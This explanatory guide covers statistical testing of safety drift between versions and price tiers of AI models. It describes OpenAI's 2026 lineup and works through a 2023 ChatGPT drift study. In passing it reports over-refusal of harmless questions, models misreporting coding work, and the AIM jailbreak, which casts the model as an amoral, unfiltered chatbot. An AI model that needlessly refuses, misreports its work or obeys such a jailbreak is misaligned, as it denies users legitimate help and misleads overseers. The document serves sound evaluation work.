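# Testing whether a cheaper AI model's behaviour changes after an update

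## Model tiers, versions and what it means for behaviour to drift

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually sell several at once, which together make up the company's lineup. A model's tier is its place in that lineup, based on price and capability. The flagship is the most capable model generally available, and any model that sells for less belongs to a cheaper tier. Buyers tend to use cheaper models for repetitive work, such as summarising documents or answering simple questions.

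Providers replace the model in each tier every few months. The replacement usually scores better on tests of skill, but it may not refuse dangerous requests as reliably as the old model did, so a buyer has to measure that separately. Behavioural drift is a change, for better or worse, in how often a model shows a given behaviour on the same inputs.

### One lineup, July to November 2026

OpenAI's models are a convenient example because the company dates its releases. On 9 July 2026 it released three GPT-5.6 models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models' tests and safeguards, presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the number marks a model's generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are "durable capability tiers" that can advance at their own pace.

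On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists as the company's most capable model. Astra replaced Sol as the flagship, though Sol itself had not changed. New versions of Sol and Luna followed on 22 September, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) described them as mid-priced and lower-tier models. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The first price is for text the model reads and the second is for text it writes.

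| Date in 2026 | Flagship | Cheaper tiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 / 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 2.50 / 15; GPT-5.6 Luna, 1 / 6 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, 10 / 50 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 / 20; GPT-5.6 Terra, 2 / 12; GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.20 / 1.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Astra, 10 / 50 | GPT-6 Sol, 2 / 10; GPT-5.6 Terra, 2 / 12; GPT-6 Luna, 0.10 / 0.50 |

After that, the tiers stopped getting new versions at the same time. The website endoflife.date, a community-kept list of software release dates, dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to 17 November. Luna stayed at GPT-6. A buyer using the newest model in every tier in late November would have had models from three generations.

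### Choosing the predecessor

A tester who says that a model's behaviour drifted has to name the model it drifted from, and GPT-6 Sol has at least two candidates. The closest match by name is GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched as a flagship, cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol by September, and was in second place for only nineteen days. The closest earlier model by price is GPT-5.6 Terra. If GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a safety test, a tester could not tell from that comparison alone whether the update was at fault or the result only reflected a step down from a flagship to a cheaper model.

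Price is an unreliable guide to Luna's predecessor too, although Luna looks easier to match because it has been at the bottom of the lineup throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places the model roughly level with the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families. Box, a software company that offers the models to its own customers, cites OpenAI as placing Terra level with the old "mini" tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* matches Sol to the models that had no suffix. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on APIs* gives the March prices as $0.75 and $4.50 for mini and $0.20 and $1.25 for nano. At its launch price of $1 and $6, GPT-5.6 Luna therefore cost more than the mini model from the tier above. Three weeks later OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to almost exactly the price of nano. A tester who matched models by price would have picked a different predecessor in early July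 than in August.

Many customers skip versions, so the model they used before an update may not be the one that immediately preceded the new model. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI's recommended replacement has changed repeatedly. In June a developer asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether there would be any option other than GPT-5.4 mini. By August OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Terra, and OpenAI has since changed the entry to GPT-6.1 Terra. A customer who waits until the last day will get the accumulated drift of several updates at once. The same list recommends GPT-6 Luna to users of GPT-4o, a former flagship, so they will change version and drop a tier at the same time.

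At the other extreme, GPT-6 Sol was the newest Sol for just seven days before GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it. Few customers can have settled on it in that time, so most customers who move to GPT-6.1 Sol are probably switching from an older model.

Strictly, successive versions are two models that held the same tier one after the other. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna fit this definition well, and so do GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol fit it badly, because the model that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of the lineup was GPT-6 Astra, which launched at twice the input price. Comparing strict successors is useful for asking whether a provider's tier got safer, but a company about to switch models should compare the new model with whatever it runs now.

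### Three ways a model can change

**A new release under a new name** is the easiest change to test, because the old and new models are both available for a time. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, barring safety or compliance concerns, and advises customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch. Once the old model shuts down, most outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using it.

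A provider can update a model without changing the name customers use for it. That name may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot, meaning a fixed, identified version of a model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias "chat-latest" received new snapshots in June, August and October 2026. In June it stood for the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by October for the latest model available to paying subscribers. If a test result is recorded only under that name, a reader a few months later can't tell which model was tested.

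Asking for a snapshot helps, though less than it used to. GPT-5 mini had a snapshot with a date in its identifier, but the only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol has the model's name as its identifier. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. It also writes that it is "continually iterating" on its models, and that figures for models already on sale come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from figures it published earlier. It is therefore prudent to record the date of every run next to the model's name.

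A provider can change how it serves a model without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Serving a model involves hardware, software that routes and encodes requests, and filters that can block an answer. A fault in any of these can alter what the user gets. On 25 September OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing either name, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also attributed the July price cuts for Luna and Terra partly to improvements in how it serves its models. A price cut isn't evidence that behaviour changed, but it is a good time to repeat a test.

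*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists four possible causes of an observed change in a hosted model: new weights, modified safety policies, changes in the serving system, and the ordinary randomness of generated text. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The paper reserves "behavioural drift" for unintended changes that can break a customer's application. This report uses a wider definition that includes deliberate changes and improvements, because a test has to detect a change before anyone can ask whether the provider intended it.

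### From a prompt to a rate

"Safety" as a general quality cannot be counted. Particular behaviours can:

- harmful compliance, where the model helps with a request that the rules forbid;
- needless refusal, where it turns down a harmless one;
- flattery, where it agrees with the user against the facts;
- insecure code, where the program it writes contains a known type of weakness;
- misreporting its own work, for instance by claiming that it ran a test it never ran.

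The first two have to be counted together, because a model that refuses every request never complies with a harmful one but is also useless.

For each count, the tester sends prompts to the model, and a grader labels each response safe or unsafe according to a stated rule. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. The unsafe rate is the number of unsafe labels divided by the number of responses, so 12 unsafe responses out of 400 give a rate of 3%.

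The GPT-5.6 system card describes a test that used past ChatGPT conversations with the earlier GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new version of the last reply in each conversation, and an automatic grader labelled the new replies. The estimated rate of harassment violations was about 8.6 per 100,000 turns.

At that rate, a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations would most likely contain no violations, so testers often collect difficult prompts instead. OpenAI built its main set for disallowed content around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The same caution applies to OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Sol and Luna for misleading claims about coding work. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) notes that the company chose some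 of the tasks to elicit dishonesty and ran the models at maximum effort. A rate from such a set can still show that one version does worse than another, but not how often a user will run into the problem.

The grader can drift as well. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across its reports. If a tester takes the old model's rate from a July document and the new model's from a September one, part of the difference may come from a stricter grader. The tester can avoid this by running both versions again on the same prompts and settings, with one grader for all the responses.

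### Three comparisons

People who ask whether a cheaper model "got less safe" may be asking any of three questions, which can have opposite answers.

| Comparison | Difference in unsafe rates | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tier against its predecessor | new cheaper model − old cheaper model | Did the update change this tier? | GPT-6 Luna against GPT-5.6 Luna |
| A tier against its flagship | cheaper model − flagship, same date | Does the buyer give up safety by paying less? | GPT-6 Luna against GPT-6 Astra |
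| The change in one tier against the change in the other | (new cheaper − old cheaper) − (new flagship − old flagship) | Did the gap between the tiers grow? | The step from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna, against the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |

Suppose a cheaper model's unsafe rate falls from 4% to 3% in an update, while the flagship's falls from 2% to 0.5% (these figures are invented). The cheaper model is now safer than its predecessor but further behind the flagship, because the gap between them has widened from 2 percentage points to 2.5.

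Providers' announcements often compare a new, cheaper model with an older, more expensive one. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Luna matches GPT-5.6 Sol on factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Such comparisons help buyers choose a model, but they do not measure drift within a tier or the difference between tiers sold at the same time.

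### Why a smaller model might behave differently

A cheaper model might behave differently from its flagship, or respond differently to an update, for several plausible reasons, but all of them are still hypotheses.

Size is the obvious difference between tiers. A smaller model may follow a simple rule well but stop following it when the task gets complicated. OpenAI found that its larger models generally did better than Terra and Luna at finishing complex tasks without overwriting a user's changes. This result is consistent with a size effect, but the measure mixes skill with caution and provides little evidence about flattery or harmful compliance.

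Training may differ too. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports the company's statement that it trained the two models with methods similar to Astra's. The data and the amount of safety training could still differ, and a fix that works in a large model may work less well in a small one.

Buyers can change a model's reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does before it answers. OpenAI holds that reasoning helps its models follow its policies. Customers who choose a cheap model to save money may also turn the effort down, so the behaviour they get may not quite match what the provider tested at full effort. An outside tester can check this by running the same model at several effort settings.

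Safeguards around the model may also vary by tier. According to the system card, OpenAI serves Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The card's sentence about these classifiers does not mention Luna. OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests without such system-level safeguards, so two tiers could have similar scores in the card but differ in what reaches the user, or have different scores but give users similar results.

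## The two-proportion test, worked through on two tiers

Two versions of a model will almost never have the same unsafe rate on a test, even if nothing about the model has changed. Even after running both versions on the same prompts with one grader, a tester has to work out whether the gap between the rates is bigger than chance would produce. Testers usually start with the two-proportion test.

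A 2023 study makes a good worked example because its numbers are small enough to check by hand and it covers both a flagship and a cheaper tier. The models it tested are long out of date, so it is useful here for history and arithmetic, not as evidence about the models on sale in 2026.

### A hundred questions for four snapshots

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of the two models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 (OpenAI's flagship) and GPT-3.5 (the cheaper tier). To test safety, they wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and put them to all four snapshots. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to a low 0.1. They then labelled every response by hand as a direct answer or not. The unsafe rate is the share of direct answers.

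| Model | Tier in 2023 | Direct answers, March | Direct answers, June | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Flagship | 21 of 100 | 5 of 100 | −16 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Cheaper | 2 of 100 | 8 of 100 | +6 points |

The researchers thought OpenAI had probably put a stronger safety layer on GPT-4, and described GPT-3.5 as having become less conservative. They reported the rates without a significance test or uncertainty range. GPT-3.5's six extra answers out of 100 could be a real change or noise.

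### How far a rate moves by chance

Score each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If the model's true unsafe rate is p, the average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², and this simplifies to p(1−p). Averaging over n independent responses divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

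standard error of one rate = √( p(1−p) / n )

If a model's true rate is 5% and it is tested on 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. The model could easily score 3% on one set of 100 prompts and 7% on another.

A comparison of two versions has noise from both sides, and the variances of two independent rates add up. The tester now makes a temporary assumption, the null hypothesis, that both versions have the same true unsafe rate. If so, all the responses come from one pool, and the best estimate of the shared rate is the pooled rate p: all the unsafe responses divided by all the responses. With p₁ and p₂ as the old and new rates and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of responses, the test statistic is:

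z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

So z is the gap between the versions measured in standard errors. If the null hypothesis is true and the samples are not too small, z follows the bell-shaped normal curve and falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

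| Step | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled rate | 26 / 200 = 13% | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.76 points | 3.08 points |
| z | −16 / 4.76 = −3.36 | 6 / 3.08 = 1.95 |
| p-value | 0.0008 | 0.052 |

For GPT-4, luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tests. GPT-3.5 just misses the 5% line.

People often misread a p-value of 0.052 as a 5.2% probability that the model did not change. That probability also depends on how likely a change was before the test, which the formula does not include.

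A tester who only cares about a model getting worse might prefer a one-sided test, which counts gaps in one direction only. It would halve GPT-3.5's p-value to 0.026 and make the result significant. This is legitimate only if the tester chose the test in advance, because switching to it after seeing a p-value of 0.052 amounts to loosening the significance threshold.

Many papers report this test as Pearson's chi-squared test, which is equivalent because z squared is the chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which measures how often models invent software package names when writing code, uses chi-squared tests to compare five models in pairs and corrects for running ten tests. Its sample includes two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

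It also shows why a tester has to define n carefully. GPT-5.4-mini, at minimal reasoning effort, declined or returned no usable code in 31.5% of cases, against 1.3% for Haiku. A response without code cannot contain an invented package, so if the tester divides by all responses, a model can score better by refusing more.

### A range for the size of the change

A p-value doesn't tell a buyer how big the change was. For that the tester calculates a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are reasonably compatible with the data:

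(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ )

Across many tests, intervals built this way would contain the true difference about 95% of the time. The formula uses each version's own rate because we do not assume that the two rates are equal when calculating the interval.

GPT-4's interval is a fall of 6.9 to 25.1 points, so the improvement was at least moderate on questions like these. GPT-3.5's interval is a rise of 0.02 to 11.98 points, which barely excludes zero even though the p-value was slightly above 0.05. They differ only because the interval and the test use different estimates of the standard error. In 1998, Robert Newcombe proposed an interval that is more dependable for small counts. For GPT-3.5 it runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 13.1, which includes zero.

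For practical purposes, these results are all the same. The data are consistent with GPT-3.5 hardly changing, and also with its unsafe rate rising by 12 points. A single label could have changed the result. With one more direct answer in June, the p-value would have been 0.03, and with one more in March, it would have been 0.12.

### When unsafe answers are rare

The normal curve is a poor approximation when there are few events. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the pooled rate by the number of responses from each version, and to switch to Fisher's exact test if the result is below 5. GPT-3.5's result is exactly 5, so it just meets the threshold for keeping the two-proportion test. LibreTexts' *Fisher's Exact Test* is more cautious and recommends the exact test whenever the total sample is below 1,000.

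A BMJ statistics guide explains that Fisher's test is exact because a tester can list every combination of results with the same totals. GPT-3.5 gave ten direct answers across 100 March responses and 100 June responses. If the version made no difference, those ten answers would be like ten marked cards in a deck of 200 dealt at random into two equal piles. The probability that the March pile gets none of them is 0.0008, one is 0.0085 and two is 0.0410, which add up to 0.050. Doubling this sum to include equally lopsided splits the other way gives a p-value of 0.10.

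This is about twice the p-value from the z formula. Fisher's test tends to be too cautious, and some statisticians prefer a "mid-P" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For GPT-3.5, the mid-P version gives about 0.06.

The choice of test matters more in another part of the same study, where Chen and colleagues wrapped each sensitive question in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Their jailbreak, called AIM, sets up a story in which the model has to play an amoral chatbot without filters. GPT-4's direct answers to these prompts fell from 78 to 31, which is significant by any method. GPT-3.5's fell from 100 to 96. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12 for that drop, and it is more reliable here than the z formula because only four of the 200 responses held back a direct answer. The z formula gives 0.043, which might lead a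 tester to report that GPT-3.5 had become more resistant to jailbreaks.

In March, GPT-3.5 refused none of the 100 jailbreak prompts, but its true refusal rate could still be above zero. If an event has a true rate of p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval after zero events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this the rule of three and recommends it for samples larger than 30.

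If an AI model gives no unsafe responses out of 400, its true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.75%. To lower that limit to OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 8.6 per 100,000 turns, a tester would need nearly 35,000 responses without a violation.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If a set of 1,000 prompts contains 50 about self-harm and the model answers all 1,000 safely, the upper limit is 0.3% for the whole set but 6% for self-harm.

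When the old version gave no unsafe responses, the new one must give several before a test can detect the change. With 100 prompts per version, going from zero to five gives a Fisher p-value of 0.059, and going from zero to six gives 0.029.

### Did the two tiers change differently?

On the plain questions, GPT-4's change is significant at the 5% level and GPT-3.5's, with a p-value of 0.052, is not. That p-value is not evidence that GPT-3.5 stayed the same, and the difference in significance does not show that the tiers changed differently.

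The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this error in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Gelman later gave an example in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Most researchers would ignore a p-value of 0.2 and consider 0.005 very strong evidence. These p-values correspond to z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from two experiments of the same size, the difference between them is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance.

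The same thing can happen with model tiers. Imagine that a flagship and a cheaper model each give 20 unsafe responses to 400 prompts. After both are updated, the cheaper model gives 34 and the flagship 31. The p-value is 0.049 for the cheaper model's change and 0.11 for the flagship's, so a careless report would conclude that only the cheaper tier got worse. But the two changes differ by only three responses, and a direct test of that difference gives a z of 0.3.

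Unequal sample sizes can mislead in the same way. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* notes that two effects of the same size can differ in significance just because one study was larger. A provider that tests its flagship on more prompts than its cheaper models will tend to find statistically significant changes more often in the flagship.

The right approach is to test the difference between the changes. For the 2023 study this is:

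(8% − 2%) − (5% − 21%) = 6 + 16 = 22 points

All four rates contribute noise, so the standard error is the square root of four variances added together:

√( 0.02×0.98/100 + 0.08×0.92/100 + 0.21×0.79/100 + 0.05×0.95/100 ) = 5.5 points

Dividing 22 by 5.5 gives a z of about 4 and a p-value of about 0.00007, and the confidence interval runs from 11 to 33 points. So the tiers changed differently. The evidence for this is stronger than for a change in either tier alone, because the two moved in opposite directions.

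Testers can measure change in percentage points or in relative terms. If a flagship's unsafe rate falls from 10% to 5% and a cheaper model's falls from 2% to 1%, both rates have halved, but the flagship's has fallen by four percentage points more. A tester should decide beforehand which scale to use when judging whether the models changed differently. The choice matters little in the 2023 data, where a test on odds ratios, which measure relative change, gives a z of 3.2.

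Between March and June, the cheaper GPT-3.5 became less safe relative to the flagship GPT-4 on both kinds of prompt, but which model was safer depended on the date and the prompt. On plain questions in March, GPT-3.5 was much safer, with 2 direct answers against GPT-4's 21. By June it had 8 against 5, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). With the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 was less safe at both dates, and the gap grew from 22 points to 65.

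### What the study can and cannot support

The formulas above treat the March and June responses as independent samples, but every snapshot got the same 100 questions. Some questions are more likely than others to get a direct answer from any version, so the snapshots' results tend to be correlated. The simple test is therefore an approximation, and usually a cautious one, because it ignores this correlation and so overestimates the noise in the difference between snapshots. A matched test suits such data better, and *RefusalBench* (2026) used one when it gave the same 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus.

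The standard error also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. With one answer per question and a low temperature, most of the chance variation in these calculations comes from which 100 questions the researchers happened to write. That is the right variation to measure for a claim about sensitive questions in general. Someone interested only in these exact questions would need to know how often a snapshot gives a different answer when asked again. Chen and colleagues checked this on another task, a set of 1,506 opinion-poll questions, but did not report the same check for the sensitive questions. When the poll questions were rerun, GPT-3.5's March version gave a different answer to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, far more than reruns would explain.

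The best-known criticism concerned other parts of the study. The paper's headline result was a drop in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-4's default guess had changed, but neither version was really checking the numbers, and its ability was about equally poor at both dates.

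They also objected to the coding test, which marked an answer as a failure if any extra text surrounded the code. Chen and colleagues later reran the analysis with the extra text removed, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% to 70% instead of falling to 10%. When they also added composite numbers to the prime test, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84.0% to 51.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also applies to the sensitive questions, though they did not direct it at them. A model that refuses everything will score well on a test made up entirely of forbidden questions, just as a model that always guesses "prime" will score well on a test made up entirely of primes. GPT-4's response rate on the opinion-poll questions, which are mostly harmless, fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, so at least part of its 16-point improvement in safety may reflect a general reluctance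 to answer. GPT-3.5's response rate on the same poll rose by 2%, and its direct answers to sensitive questions also rose, so it may have become a little more willing to answer anything.

The result has two other limits. It comes from only one set of questions, and the jailbreak results show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Also, even a well-measured change in one behaviour does not settle whether a model improved overall. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that this was "very difficult to say, in general".

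### How many prompts a test needs

The GPT-3.5 result was inconclusive mainly because 100 questions per version are too few. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real change of a given size. If GPT-3.5's true rates had been 2% and 8%, the test would have detected the change only about half the time. For a rise from 5% to 8%, its power would have been about 14%.

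Testers usually aim for a power of 80% or 90% and work out the number of prompts before they start. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives the formula for two proportions:

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of prompts for each version and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from 80% power; for 90% power, the 0.842 becomes 1.282. For a rise from 5% to 8%, p̄ is 6.5%, and the part in square brackets is 1.96 × 0.3486 + 0.842 × 0.3480, which comes to 0.976. Squaring that and dividing by 0.03² gives about 1,060 prompts per version.

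| Old rate → new rate | Prompts per version, 80% power | Prompts per version, 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% → 2% | 2,320 | 3,100 |
| 2% → 4% | 1,140 | 1,530 |
| 2% → 8% | 210 | 280 |
| 5% → 6% | 8,160 | 10,920 |
| 5% → 8% | 1,060 | 1,420 |
| 5% → 10% | 430 | 580 |
| 10% → 15% | 690 | 920 |
| 20% → 25% | 1,090 | 1,460 |

The size of the change has the largest effect on the number of prompts needed, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a one-point rise from 5% takes almost eight times as many prompts as detecting a three-point rise. When the starting rate is low, a change of a given number of points takes fewer prompts to detect, but a doubling takes more. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, for example, takes more than five times as many prompts as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. With only 100 prompts per version, a model that started at 2% would have to reach about 12%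 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

These figures assume the prompts are independent. Asking the same 100 questions ten times does not produce 1,000 independent prompts, and neither does writing ten slight variations of each.

Published comparisons often leave this calculation out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the 2023 study and several later drift studies, and notes that none states the resolution of its measurement. Without that information, a reader can't interpret a result of "no change".

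*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared consecutive generations of AI models as reviewers of scientific papers. Its eleven comparisons included one step each for OpenAI's cheaper Terra and Luna tiers. The share of papers that the models would accept fell by 25 to 71 percentage points in six comparisons and stayed within 12 points in the other five. The drops are large enough to stand out even in a small sample, but the stable results are harder to interpret. One of the main comparisons used 22 papers, and at that sample size, with acceptance rates near 50%, the simple test needs a gap of about 30 points to reach significance. Using the same papers for every model improves the precision somewhat, but a shift of ten points could still go unnoticed.

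Testing whether two tiers changed differently takes more responses than testing one tier, because the result combines the noise from four measured rates instead of two. For example, a cheaper model might go from 5% to 8% while its flagship stays at 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that three-point difference between the tiers, a tester needs about 1,900 prompts for each of the four model versions, or more than 7,500 responses in total. Detecting only the cheaper model's rise takes about 2,100 responses in total.

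## When a difference is real, and when it is large enough to matter

The two-proportion test needs so many prompts partly because it does not take into account which prompts produced the unsafe answers. It also assumes that all the responses are independent and that the tester runs only one test, assumptions that comparisons of model versions usually break. A tester will miss real changes by ignoring that both versions answered the same prompts, and will report changes that never happened by ignoring repeated prompts or multiple tests.

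Even a correct test shows only that a change is real. To decide whether the change matters, someone has to choose a threshold, and researchers disagree about how to choose it.

### Matching the prompts

Imagine that an old and a new version answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the number of unsafe answers rises from 50 to 68. Behind those totals, 30 prompts turned unsafe and 12 turned safe:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
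| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version safe | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version unsafe | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The two-proportion test uses only the totals. It gives a z of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.09, so a tester would not call the change significant.

A matched test uses only the flips, the prompts on which the versions gave different outcomes. If the update left the overall unsafe rate unchanged, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, so the 42 flips should behave like 42 tosses of a fair coin. With b prompts turning unsafe and c turning safe, McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is:

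z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (30 − 12) / √42 = 2.8

The p-value is 0.005, or 0.008 if the tester calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. The same 2,000 responses now give strong evidence that the new version is worse.

The matched test is more sensitive because most of the variation between prompts cancels out. Prompts that draw unsafe answers from both versions, or from neither, provide no information about the update. When there is no net change, the variance of the difference between the two rates is the flip rate divided by the number of prompts. Here that gives a standard error of 0.65 points, compared with 1.05 for the unmatched test.

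In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided form of this test for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has damaged it. On one large Llama model, they detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 points across about 20,000 questions. When they reran an unchanged smaller model with the same command, 1.3% of its results flipped. Because some flips are noise, testers also run a null test, which compares a model with itself.

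Matching also works for scores that are not simply safe or unsafe. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises testers to subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of those differences. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this can cut the variance by a third or more without extra testing. It requires the results for each prompt, so an outsider who has only two published rates must use the unmatched test.

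Kübler and colleagues go further and suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since they cost money and add nothing to the test. On one large question set, this nearly halved the number of questions while keeping most of the flips. In a safety test, however, a new version may fail on a prompt that the old version always handled well, and a tester who has removed that prompt will miss the failure. The remaining prompts are also unusually difficult, so the unsafe rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate on the original set.

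### Asking the same prompt many times

A tester who has only 100 prompts might put each one to the model ten times and count 1,000 responses. How much this helps depends on the within-prompt correlation ρ, which measures how alike a model's answers to the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if the model always gives the same outcome. With n prompts asked k times each, the responses are worth this many independent ones:

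effective sample size = n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180. Asking each prompt 100 times would only raise it to 198, and further repetition could not raise it above 200.

Suppose the unsafe rate rises from 5% to 8% in such a test. If the tester treats the 1,000 responses from each version as independent, the two-proportion test gives a z of 2.7 and a p-value of 0.007. Using the effective sample size instead gives a z of 1.2 and a p-value of 0.25.

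Prompts can also come in clusters, as when a safety tester writes several variations on one dangerous request or translates it into ten languages. Miller found that the standard error that accounts for clusters was three times the one that ignores them on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice on a maths test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages. Anthropic, where Miller works, warns that ignoring clusters can lead researchers to find a difference between models when there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* asks every question in six wordings in two of its three sets of prompts. It avoids this error by counting each question, rather than each wording, as one independent unit.

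Repetition is still useful if the tester averages each prompt's answers before comparing prompts. In one of Miller's examples, averaging two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with using one, and averaging six cut it by five-ninths. Repetition could not cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest came from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the model answer more consistently, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. A prompt might look entirely safe at temperature zero even though it draws an unsafe answer one time in five for users at the normal setting.

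### Testing many behaviours at once

A tester who checks seven behaviours in each of three tiers runs 21 tests. If no behaviour has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. A single significant result picked out for a report may therefore be noise.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 21 tests then needs a p-value below 0.05 / 21, or 0.0024, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The tester also misses more real regressions. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual level has only a 41% chance after the correction. To get back to 80%, the tester needs about 1.9 times as many prompts, so detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take around 2,000 prompts per version for each behaviour instead of 1,060.

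A false-discovery correction is less strict. It allows occasional false alarms but is designed to keep their expected share of the flagged results below a chosen level, such as 5%. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k / 21. The tester then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags the results from rank 1 through rank k.

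Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the tester would flag five behaviours. The Bonferroni correction leaves one, and the false-discovery procedure leaves four.

For safety testing, there is a good case for screening at the ordinary 5% level and then using new prompts to retest whatever is flagged. A false alarm wastes some money and time, while a missed regression may reach users. If 21 comparisons have no real difference and each round uses the 5% level, the chance that at least one is flagged in both rounds is about 5%, much the same as with Bonferroni. A real regression with an 80% chance of detection in each round has a 64% chance of being detected in both, compared with 41% under Bonferroni.

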